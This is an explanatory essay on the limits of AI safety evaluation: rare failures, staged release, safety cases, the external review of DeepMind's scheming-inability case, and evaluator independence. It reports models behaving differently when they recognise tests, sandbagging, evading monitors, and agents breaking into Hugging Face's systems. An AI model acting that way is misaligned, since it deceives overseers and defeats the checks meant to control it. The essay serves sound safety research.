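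Repairing faults also brings smaller and smaller gains, because testers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a military-style command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

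A system can also change without any change to the model. For example, a developer might give an assistant access to the user's email after it has completed 300,000 test conversations without a problem. Those tests may still show that it answers questions well, but they contain no evidence about which emails it would send.

### When the model recognises a test

A model can also behave differently in tests than in real use, even when the questions are alike. In 2025 and 2026, researchers who measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, generally found that leading models were better than chance at this, though far from perfect. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test, and in some experiments they behaved better when they did. This matters even if the model has no plan to deceive, because training may have made it more cautious with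 inputs that look like the tests developers use.

Running more tests does not help if the model recognises them and behaves differently. If a model never fails when it detects a test but fails in 1 of every 1,000 real conversations, 300 million recognisable tests will show no failures, just as 300,000 would. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise, for example by basing them on real conversations with the users' permission. They can also check whether behaviour changes when they add or remove signs of a test, but this covers only the signs they think of.

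Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real use for a test. In most of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its models treated real systems as part of the exercise. A model that behaves worse when it believes nothing is at stake may cause harm in this situation.

### A theorem about hidden triggers

In a preprint, Srivastava states the problem of rare conditions as a theorem about black-box evaluation, in which the evaluator sees a model's outputs but not its internal workings. The theorem compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except when an input contains a "trigger", which could be snow, a type of user, or any sign that the model is in real use. The trigger appears in at most a share ε of test inputs but in at least a share δ of real ones. It causes an average extra loss of L, on a scale from 0 to 1.

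Whatever method the evaluator uses to estimate risk from m random test inputs, its expected error for at least one of the two models will be no smaller than

(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

The last factor is the chance that no trigger appears in the test. When none appears, both models give the same answers, so the evaluator has to give both the same risk estimate. But their risks in real use differ by at least δ × L, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

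Suppose the trigger appears in 1 of every 10 million test inputs and in 10% of real ones, and always causes the maximum loss. With 300,000 tests, the expected error is at least

(0.10 × 1 / 4) × 0.97 = 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The rule of three would limit the risk to 0.001% on the same clean test. Both calculations are correct, but the rule of three assumes that triggers are as rare in use as in the test. To have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger even once, the evaluator would need 30 million tests.

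The result rests on a standard statistical method and describes the worst case. It applies when the dangerous model shows no sign of danger without the trigger and the evaluator has no data from real use. The theorem shows that a black-box test that finds no problems cannot by itself rule out such a trigger. Srivastava states that the theorem does not imply that ordinary trained models contain one.

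Srivastava shows that evaluators gain no advantage by choosing each question in light of earlier answers if the triggers are scattered at random. But random triggers would on average be as rare in use as in testing, so the hidden risk would be small. To construct a trigger that is common in use but practically impossible to find, Srivastava needs a cryptographic secret that someone in the deployment environment knows and the evaluator does not. That construction matters for deliberate sabotage but is weak evidence about faults that arise by accident in training.

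### Forecasting from near misses

When a model passes a test without failing, evaluators can learn more by measuring how close it came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if someone repeats the same request a thousand times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the share of attempts in which the model complies. The paper found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests rises in a regular way as the set grows.

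As a simplified example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests succeeds 0.1% of the time, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. Then −ln(probability) has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of requests, the forecasts are as follows.

| Number of requests | −ln(probability) | Success rate of the most dangerous request |
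|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | about 5% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | about 13% |

Jones and colleagues fitted this kind of curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in each test set. They tried it on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful answer because it takes little computation. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the most dangerous request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

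The forecasts can give developers an early warning, which the rule of three cannot do because it counts a near miss the same as a firm refusal. But a tenfold error is large for a safety limit. The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 900 requests to 1.2 billion would take more than six. Jones and colleagues also assume that test requests and later requests come from the same source, and they did not study attackers who adapt. Their method therefore addresses the rarity of failures but not the mismatch between test and use.

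### Releasing in stages

A staged release deals with that mismatch directly, because the evidence comes from real use. Suppose a developer gives a new version to a random 1% of 1.2 billion weekly users, who have 12 million conversations in the first week. If monitoring finds no failures, the rule of three puts the rate below 1 in 4 million, so a full release would cause at most about 300 failures a week. The size of the service cancels out of this calculation. If a share f of users has the new version and the monitor recognises a share s of failures, then

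limit on failures at full release = 3 / (f × s)

over a period of the same length. With f at 1% and a monitor that recognises only one failure in ten, the limit rises from 300 to 3,000. Extending the trial to 10% of users brings it back to 300, but exposes ten times as many people.

Random selection matters because volunteers for early access may use a product differently from other users. Attackers may also wait until the full release or take longer than a week to find a weakness. Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts during monitoring, where fresh data would make the estimates less vulnerable to changes in use.

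How a system is introduced also affects how much its results can prove. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both report 94% accuracy. Hospital A randomized its rollout, records when clinicians overrule the system and watches for changes in its errors. Hospital B let clinicians use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Hospital A can be much more confident in defending a decision to keep the system.

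### Smaller claims with an end date

Evaluators can also narrow the claim they have to prove. The pharmacy chain with the assistant for over-the-counter medicines might claim that the current version, without new tools, recommends a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations with customers in English or Polish over the next three months. About 30,000 representative trials with no dangerous recommendations would support this. If the assistant has 20,000 conversations a week, the limit allows two dangerous recommendations a week. The claim no longer applies if the pharmacy changes the model or offers the assistant to hospitals.

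Two dangerous recommendations a week may still be too many, so the pharmacy could have a pharmacist check every answer about doses. If the pharmacist catches nine errors in ten, about one dangerous recommendation will get through every five weeks. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines based on similar reasoning. Under those guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which favours separate safety mechanisms. But Littlewood and Strigini also warn against treating two safeguards as independent, because a case that defeats one is often difficult for the other. If the pharmacist catches only half of the assistant's errors on unusual prescriptions, most of the remaining errors will concern those prescriptions.

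Developers do not always state the limits of their safety claims. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the published argument did not specify whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The argument also relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which DeepMind was working to improve, so the reviewers wanted a justified period of validity and a statement of which behaviour would invalidate the argument.

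A narrow safety claim makes the trials more likely to resemble actual use and sets a date by which evaluators must reassess it, but the underlying uncertainty remains.

### How far studies of real users help

Studies of real users help much more with some of these problems than with others, and studies that recruit participants have different strengths from monitoring a live service.

| Problem | Recruited participants | Monitoring of live use |
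|---|---|---|
| Test conversations differ from real ones | Reduces it if participants resemble users | Largely removes it for current users |
| Failures are rare | Leaves it, because samples are small | Reduces it if the monitor recognises failures |
| Some users look for failures | Leaves it unless some participants act as attackers | Reveals past attempts, but new ones may differ |
| The system changes | Leaves it until someone repeats the study | Reduces it, after people have met the new version |
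| The model recognises tests | Reduces it if the study looks like ordinary use | Reduces it, though the model may still mistake real use for a test |

Small studies are weak evidence that a failure is rare. If none of the 19 field testers in NIST's pilot had encountered a particular fault, it could still have affected up to about 15% of users.

The same studies can be strong evidence against a safety claim. The Oxford experiment with medical chatbots showed, with only a few hundred people per group, that a model's medical knowledge did not reliably lead to good decisions. User studies can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody had defined, whereas the rule of three bounds the rate only of failures that evaluators know how to count. A few dozen well-observed users can be enough to refute a claim that a serious failure is rare, although supporting that claim takes a great deal of evidence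 from conditions close to real use.

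## How safety cases use evaluation results

Companies rarely have complete evidence from conditions close to real use when they have to decide on a release. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have dealt with similar gaps for decades by combining test results with other evidence in a structured argument called a safety case. AI developers and government safety institutes have begun to adopt this method, and Google DeepMind has published a safety case about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

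### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, a statement that is either true or false, such as "this footbridge can safely carry 200 people at once". The context gives the conditions under which the engineers make the claim, such as that only pedestrians use the bridge and that it closes in high winds. Evidence is anything that establishes a relevant fact, such as a test in which the bridge held sandbags weighing as much as 300 people. The argument explains why that fact supports the claim. Here, the sandbags weighed 50% more than the permitted crowd, and the deck showed no lasting bend.

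A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. For example, people walking in step can make a bridge sway, which a load test with sandbags doesn't reproduce. Engineers call this an undercutting defeater because the test result is still valid but no longer supports the claim that the bridge is safe for a crowd. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a crack that opened under a crowd of 150. The engineers could address the doubt about walking by fitting dampers, lowering the crowd limit or testing the bridge with a walking crowd. If they leave it unanswered, they have to state how much risk remains and why they accept it.

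In larger safety cases, engineers split the main claim into sub-claims and keep splitting until a piece of evidence can support each one directly. Critics can respond with a counter-case, an argument that the evidence does not establish the conclusion. Critics of the footbridge case could make this argument without showing that the bridge will collapse.

### Why engineers do not rely on tests alone

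Aviation, car making, nuclear power and medical devices never treat tests of the finished product as sufficient evidence of safety, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A test covers only one version of the product, so someone also has to control later changes. The test equipment may be faulty, so it needs an independent check. Managers could also cut the safety staff a month after a good result. Engineers therefore add evidence about how the developer works and who has the authority to stop a release.

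Khlaaf gives another reason, which concerns how software fails. Relays wear out at random, at a rate engineers can measure, but a software fault is a design mistake that causes a failure whenever certain conditions arise. Past failure rates are therefore a poor guide to conditions that have not arisen yet. Engineers set a safety integrity level for each safety function, which is a target for how often it may fail when needed. Stricter levels require developers to use more rigorous methods, and assessors check that they did.

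This approach works less well for AI. As Khlaaf points out, the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. An assessor can relate a flight computer's code to its behaviour, but can learn little from a chatbot's training code about the advice it will give. AI developers therefore depend heavily on behavioural tests, which other industries refuse to use as the only evidence.

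### Arguing about hazards that nobody has listed

Traditional safety cases begin with a list of what could go wrong. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of generative AI cannot complete such a list in advance, because they discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. The team, mostly from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies and developed reusable templates for AI safety cases.

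Their pattern for unlisted hazards starts from the restricted claim that the system is safe for certain tasks, in a stated context and under stated controls. Three arguments support this claim.

- The controls, such as limits on access and on the number of requests, work as designed.
- Developers have explained and dealt with the cause of each hazard that testers found.
- After the repair, the measured failure rate is below a stated limit, allowing for statistical error.

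Developers continue to search for hazards after release, and what they find goes back into the safety case.

Suppose testers find that an assistant reveals its hidden instructions when a user asks for them as a poem. The developer works out why, adds a filter and measures how often the new version leaks. The filter may not stop the next trick, but a leak will do little damage if the hidden instructions contain nothing confidential.

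In this pattern, only the controls protect people from hazards that nobody has found yet. The pattern also gives no estimate of how many such hazards remain. Evaluators could add one using a formula by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good:

chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds of failure seen exactly once / conversations examined.

If a sample of 100,000 conversations contained 12 kinds of failure, five of which appeared only once, the chance that a new conversation would involve a kind of failure missing from the sample would be about 5 in 100,000. A service with a million conversations a year could then expect about 50 such conversations. The estimate depends on use staying the same and on examiners recognising every failure. It does not measure how serious the new failures would be.

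Lee and colleagues found that existing safety cases often omit information readers need to judge them. Many included the claim that an AI system was no worse than some alternative, without establishing how safe the alternative was or how large a difference would matter. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and decisions after release.

### Borrowed words

In 2023, Khlaaf warned that AI developers were adopting the terms of safety engineering without its methods, citing "red teaming" as one example. In cybersecurity, it means staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and resist it. AI developers use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then updating the model, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing. A customer with a security background might read "we red-teamed the model" and wrongly assume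 that someone had tested the company's ability to respond to an attack.

Khlaaf makes a similar criticism of "failure modes and effects analysis", a method for tracing what happens when a part breaks. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random, and it does not cover harmful behaviour that emerges from a system as a whole. Applying it to a model can produce an impressive table that leaves out the main dangers. She worries that such terms imply a rigour nobody has applied, and so create a false sense of safety.

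The same could happen with the term "safety case". In one type of argument that Lee and colleagues catalogue, a developer claims that its system follows its own safety framework and that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". An aircraft maker can make roughly this argument because its industry's standards have been corrected after accidents over many years. An AI company that wrote its framework two years ago has no comparable record, so it needs separate evidence for the second claim.

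The documents that normally accompany a safety case include a log of hazards with their causes and severity, a numerical risk target, and an estimate of the risk that remains after all precautions. Readers can ask for these documents to check whether a developer has adopted the method or only its name. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, the best-documented test of the method on a leading AI model, came with none of them.

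### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Scheming means that a model knowingly and covertly pursues an aim its developer did not intend. DeepMind published its safety case in May 2025, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* followed in April 2026. A team of six worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. Its authors are from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop Assurance 2.0, the method they used. It requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion.

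Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on a single view too early. The team then checked the logic of each step and independently worked out how the system could lead to severe harm. Because DeepMind had not described the whole system, the reviewers modeled it as eleven components, including tools, memory, monitors and human overseers. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model itself.

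DeepMind argued that a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming. One is stealth, the ability to get round oversight, at the level of the most skilled people. The other is at least basic situational awareness, the ability to reason about itself and its surroundings. With H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, the argument runs:

- if H, then both S and A;
- not S, or not A;
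- therefore not H.

The logic is valid, so the conclusion is only as good as the two premises.

The reviewers dispute the first premise by citing cases of great damage without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Knight Capital is a weak example because the reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

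Both events were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerns deliberate deception. They are still relevant because DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, and that a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. If one careless change can get past ordinary controls, a model might not need to conceal a harmful change very well to get it past them.

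The reviewers also describe how staff could create the danger by mistake. In one scenario, a researcher tests an agent in an environment that should be closed but has internet access and powerful credentials, and the agent gains a foothold outside. Less than three months later, agents that OpenAI was testing reached Hugging Face's systems. That incident involved another company and fell well short of severe harm, but it shows that the scenario was realistic.

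### The counter-case against the tests

In their main counter-case, the reviewers dispute the second premise, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two abilities. DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could not complete a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests.

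The strength of the evidence that a model lacks awareness depends heavily on how many of its test failures are independent. If a model is twice as likely to fail each test when it lacks awareness as when it has it, eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that it lacks awareness by 2¹¹, or 2,048. Three would multiply them by only 2³, or 8.

Another five tests measured stealth. The reviewers thought that two of them meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other, it had to get forbidden content past an automated monitor. Two others counted weakly against the claim. One of these tested whether models could sabotage people's decisions, and the models swayed the decision without detection 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers added that this result reflects persuasion more than stealth.

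A model can fail such tests without lacking the ability, for example because it gives up early or uses its tools badly. It can also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind listed this as a limitation but did not rule it out. Sandbagging particularly weakens an either-or argument. Suppose DeepMind were 90% confident that the model lacked stealth and 90% confident that it lacked awareness. If the two judgments were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. But sandbagging would make both wrong together, and the chance could then be as high as 10%.

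The reviewers concluded that the results gave moderate support to narrow claims about how Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved on these tests. They found only weak support for the claim that the model lacks the two abilities in deployment, where memory, tools and accumulated context could partly compensate.

They also argue, more generally, that behavioural tests of a black box cannot on their own justify a high-stakes decision. One reason is that systems that can cause severe harm typically need a demonstrated failure rate of around one in a billion, which counting trials without failures cannot establish. This reason only partly applies to DeepMind's case, because DeepMind claimed that the model lacked an ability, which can take far fewer than a billion trials to show.

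Another of the reviewers' reasons applies more directly. A test records what a model did, so it cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it and does not act on it. More tests of the same kind would not resolve this, so the developer would need different evidence, such as studies of the model's internal workings or controls that would hold even if the model had the ability. The reviewers' general claim therefore seems right for dangerous abilities that a model could conceal, but less convincing for abilities it has no means or reason to hide.

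The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or intended it as research. If it was research, the missing hazard log matters much less. But DeepMind cites the safety case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which describes the model to the public, so readers could reasonably take it as support for the release. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review includes no reply, and a web search found none elsewhere.

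### A case for a medical advice assistant

The parts of a safety case that evaluations can support are easier to see with a more ordinary product. Suppose a company wants to offer a medical advice assistant to adults in Ireland during 2027. Users describe a new symptom in English, and the assistant advises them how urgently to seek care. The domain of use excludes children, pregnancy and questions about prescribed drugs. The company expects a million conversations in the year, 20,000 of them about emergencies.

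The main claim is that version 3 of the assistant will not make serious harm from late treatment more common in Ireland in 2027. Evaluations can help support five of its sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Layer | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant recognises an emergency from a full description | Capability | Emergencies written by doctors, with answers in free text | The written cases are tidier than real ones |
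| 2. It refers questions outside its domain to a nurse | Capability and human interaction | Red teaming, and trials with ordinary users | A parent describes a child's symptoms as their own |
| 3. Users underrate emergencies no more often than people who use their normal sources | Human interaction | A randomised trial | Healthy volunteers behave differently from ill people |
| 4. This also holds for older people and people with limited English | Human interaction | Extra participants from both groups | The groups are too small to reveal a difference |
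| 5. The assistant does not crowd emergency departments with people who don't need them | Systemic impact | A first release in randomly chosen counties | People in the other counties use a rival chatbot |

For sub-claim 1, by the rule of three, 300 representative emergencies without a mistake would put the error rate below 1%, which still allows up to 200 missed emergencies in the year. The company also cannot rely on this test alone, because in the Oxford experiment with medical chatbots, people using the models did much worse than the models did on their own.

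Sub-claim 3 is therefore the most important, and its strength depends on what "no more often" means. No trial can show that two rates are exactly equal, so the company has to choose a margin by which the assistant may be worse. The sample-size formula for comparing two rates of harm also works here if the margin replaces the difference between the rates. If 30% of people underrate emergencies in both groups and the margin is 5 percentage points, the trial needs about 1,320 people in each group. But even if the trial succeeded, almost 5 extra people in every 100 could still underrate an emergency, or nearly 1,000 over the year. Reducing the margin to 1 point would limit this to about 200 people, but each group would need about 33,000 participants.

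A company that chose its margin after seeing the results could always pick one that it met. Srivastava and Sah want organisations to specify in advance how much confidence a decision requires, and the margin should be set in advance too.

### Sub-claims that no evaluation can support

The main claim also depends on four sub-claims about the future, for which the company needs something other than test results.

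| Sub-claim | Why an evaluation is not enough | What has to support it |
|---|---|---|
| 6. The assistant in use remains the one that evaluators tested | A result describes only the tested version | A contract that fixes the model version, and new tests before any change |
| 7. Faults that nobody has listed will harm few people | Nobody can write a test for a fault they have not thought of | Design limits, such as giving no drug doses and showing the emergency number with every answer, together with monitoring |
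| 8. People who come to harm can get help and compensation | This is a promise about future conduct | A complaints line with clinical staff, and insurance |
| 9. The company will withdraw the assistant if it proves dangerous | A drill can show that staff are able to withdraw it, but not that managers will agree to | Written triggers, and a named person with the power to act on them |

Sub-claim 6 is easy to overlook. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products run on another company's model, and the product owner may have no control over when that company updates it. Even if the Irish company did everything right, it could find in June that its evidence applied to a model it no longer used.

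Evaluators can still measure parts of sub-claims 7 and 9. Suppose a new fault appears r times a week, monitoring recognises a share s of its occurrences, and the company takes d weeks to withdraw the assistant after the first warning. The average number of people who meet the fault is then roughly

1 / s + r × d.

If monitoring recognises one occurrence in ten, about ten people will encounter a fault before the first warning, however rare the fault is. A fault in 1 of every 10,000 conversations would appear about twice a week, so a two-week delay in withdrawing the assistant would bring the total to about 14 people. A fault in 1 of every 100 conversations would appear about 192 times a week, and the same delay would bring the total to about 395. The company should therefore work on its monitoring for rare faults, but it gains more from being able to withdraw the assistant quickly when faults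 are common.

The company can estimate s by planting known faults in a sample of conversations, and d by holding drills. The formula gives the number of people who encounter the fault, while design limits affect how badly it harms them. None of this shows that managers would accept losing revenue when the warning comes.

All nine sub-claims have to hold, unlike in DeepMind's argument, where one of two was enough. If an assessor had 95% confidence in each and the doubts were independent, the chance that all nine held would be 0.95⁹, or about 63%. Reaching 95% confidence in the main claim would require more than 99% in each sub-claim, which is implausible for a promise about what a company's managers will do. A more honest company would publish its confidence in each part and narrow the main claim, for example to six months and a few counties.

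### Whether a safety case disguises weak evidence

A sceptic could object that this structure makes poor evidence look better than it is. Developers usually write their own safety cases, and they want to release the product. They can choose sub-claims that their existing tests already support, and a large diagram may discourage readers from checking whether the most important claim has any evidence behind it. The reviewers of DeepMind's case share part of this concern. They warn that a safety case improves an organisation's understanding of risk only if the organisation does not treat it as compliance paperwork.

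Lee and colleagues unintentionally provide an example in their safety case for a system in which GPT-4o replaces one of the two people who score bids for a government contract. Its main claim is that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. In a trial with 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency averaged 3.0% between two human reviewers and 2.8% between a human and the model.

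But they set the limit for inconsistency at 5%, so the new process could have passed even if it was clearly less consistent than the old one. The main claim, however, was that it was no worse. Agreement is also weak evidence of fairness, because two reviewers who favour the same kind of supplier will agree. The claim covers much more than this comparison can support, and the formal layout makes the gap easier to miss.

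Defenders of safety cases can reply that a reader can find this mismatch only because Lee and colleagues wrote down the claim, the comparison and the limit. If the government department had announced only that its new system had "performed well in testing", nobody outside could have noticed that the limit was too loose. DeepMind likewise listed many of the defeaters in its own argument, including sandbagging and the small size of its human comparison groups, which gave the reviewers a place to start.

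The reply is convincing for safety cases that developers publish in enough detail, but a gap can remain after a safety case exposes it. DeepMind acknowledged several serious doubts and still concluded that its argument would hold for the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. Someone who saw only the conclusion would not have learned of those doubts.

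Finding the gaps also takes skill and a willingness to look for them. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more of the problems on their first reading of DeepMind's case. The reviewers followed Leveson's advice to try to show that the system is unsafe, because the people who wrote the safety case have usually spent months looking for reasons to believe the opposite. One round of criticism still took about four person-months. Two people working full-time would need two months, which is longer than the roughly seven weeks a leading model typically stays at the top.

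## Who evaluates and who decides what is safe enough

Even with unlimited time, reviewers would reach a point where more evidence could not settle the matter. Suppose the Irish company's medical advice assistant has two settings, and everyone accepts these figures for a year of use.

| Setting | Emergencies missed | Needless hospital visits |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 60,000 |
| Relaxed | 200 | 20,000 |

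The cautious setting catches 150 more emergencies but leads to 40,000 extra visits, or about 267 for each additional emergency caught. No trial can show whether this is worthwhile, because the answer depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary visit. It also depends on whose losses count, since the extra visits lengthen the queue for patients who have never used the assistant.

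Value judgements also affect the measurements. If three of ten raters find an answer demeaning and the evaluator records the majority label, the answer counts as harmless, even if those three are the only raters from the group it describes. Weidinger and colleagues report criticism that combining labels this way bypasses minority views. They also note that the people who label data tend to be young, female, educated and white.

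### Who may set the limit

Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to identify and document these choices so that others can hold them to account. They consider a threshold legitimate only if it comes from a suitable institution or process, such as an expert group, a democratic body, or a fair deliberation that centres on the people a system may affect. Such decisions should remain open to revision and can differ between places. Weidinger and colleagues also expect participation to improve evaluations by directing them towards the most significant risks.

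Deliberation is slow. A citizens' panel that met for six months would, like a slow user study, report after newer models had taken the lead. This delay matters less for setting limits than for running tests. A panel's decision about how many missed emergencies are tolerable still applies when a new model arrives, because the question is about medicine rather than a particular model.

Participation can also exploit the people who take part. They give their time and describe painful experiences, and the company may use their presence as an endorsement while ignoring what they said. Weidinger and colleagues warn that a simplistic idea of inclusion can objectify and exploit people. Paying participants and letting them publish their dissent would help, but the company would also have to say beforehand which decision depends on their input.

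The panel may not agree either. A vote can settle a single number fairly well. If members favor limits of 10, 50 or 200 missed emergencies, and each prefers limits closer to their own, a limit of 50 beats both alternatives. Priorities are harder to settle by vote, for example when three groups of equal size must choose which harm the company should tackle first.

| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
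|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | Late treatment | Leaked records | Worse advice in poor English |
| Privacy campaigners | Leaked records | Worse advice in poor English | Late treatment |
| Recent migrants | Worse advice in poor English | Late treatment | Leaked records |

Two of three groups rank late treatment above leaked records, two rank leaked records above worse advice, and two rank worse advice above late treatment. Each option loses a majority vote to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the winner. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Deliberation may change some minds and will at least reveal people's objections, but some institution still has to make the decision and answer for it.

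### The limits companies set for themselves

Developers currently make most of the decisions about what is safe enough for the most dangerous capabilities, and publish them in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

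The researchers scored companies on 65 weighted criteria in four areas, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. A firm commitment earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". One or two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two more reviewed them all. The overall score is the average of the four area scores. The table also shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

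| Area | Median company | Highest company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8%. As the last column shows, a company could score three times the median by adopting what its competitors have already promised, so much of the gap does not come from a lack of known methods.

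All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so it is hard to know in advance which test result would stop a release. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, so their standards could fall together. No company scored above 10% on searching for kinds of risk not already listed, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

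These scores rate what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than that. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold, even a badly chosen one. SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026. But the finding that most frameworks are vague is fairly secure, because Stelling and colleagues publish the quotations behind each score for readers to check.

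### Goodhart's law and hidden tests

A company that sets its own limits usually also runs the tests, which can make the results misleading even if everyone is honest. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which answers 1% of requests harmfully, and tests them all on the same 1,000 questions. The versions will average about 10 harmful answers, but by chance the best will typically give only four or five. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, readers will think it about twice as safe as it is, because it would give about 10 harmful answers on 1,000 new questions. Training the model to do well on the original questions would further widen the gap between its published score and its actual safety.

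Weidinger and colleagues separate tests that guide development from tests that provide assurance. Developers need the development tests often and should see the results. They should not be able to see or reconstruct the assurance tests, so other people have to build and run those. Even a hidden test becomes less reliable each time a developer learns the model's score and adjusts the model in response, because the developer is then partly optimizing for the test. The evaluator therefore has to limit the feedback and replace the questions.

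Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a test is valid. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing the definition of the harm, the method and some sample questions, and by releasing the full set when it retires the test. Keeping the questions from the developer is also difficult, because unless the developer releases the model for others to run, evaluators normally have to send their questions to the developer's computers, where it could record them.

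### Independence and access

An evaluator with no ties to a company can choose what to test and publish the results, but has only the access that any customer has. Anyone who wants to examine unreleased models or training data needs the company's permission, and the company can attach conditions.

When the nonprofit METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let it read the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary users do not see. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its published account. METR disclosed this at the top of the account, but readers cannot tell what it would have written without these conditions.

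Evaluators can be as short of time as they are of access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The three had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

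In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee level" access. OpenAI soon published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that would only embarrass the company.

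The two companies then sought strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

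In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table draws on thezvi's description of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
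| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
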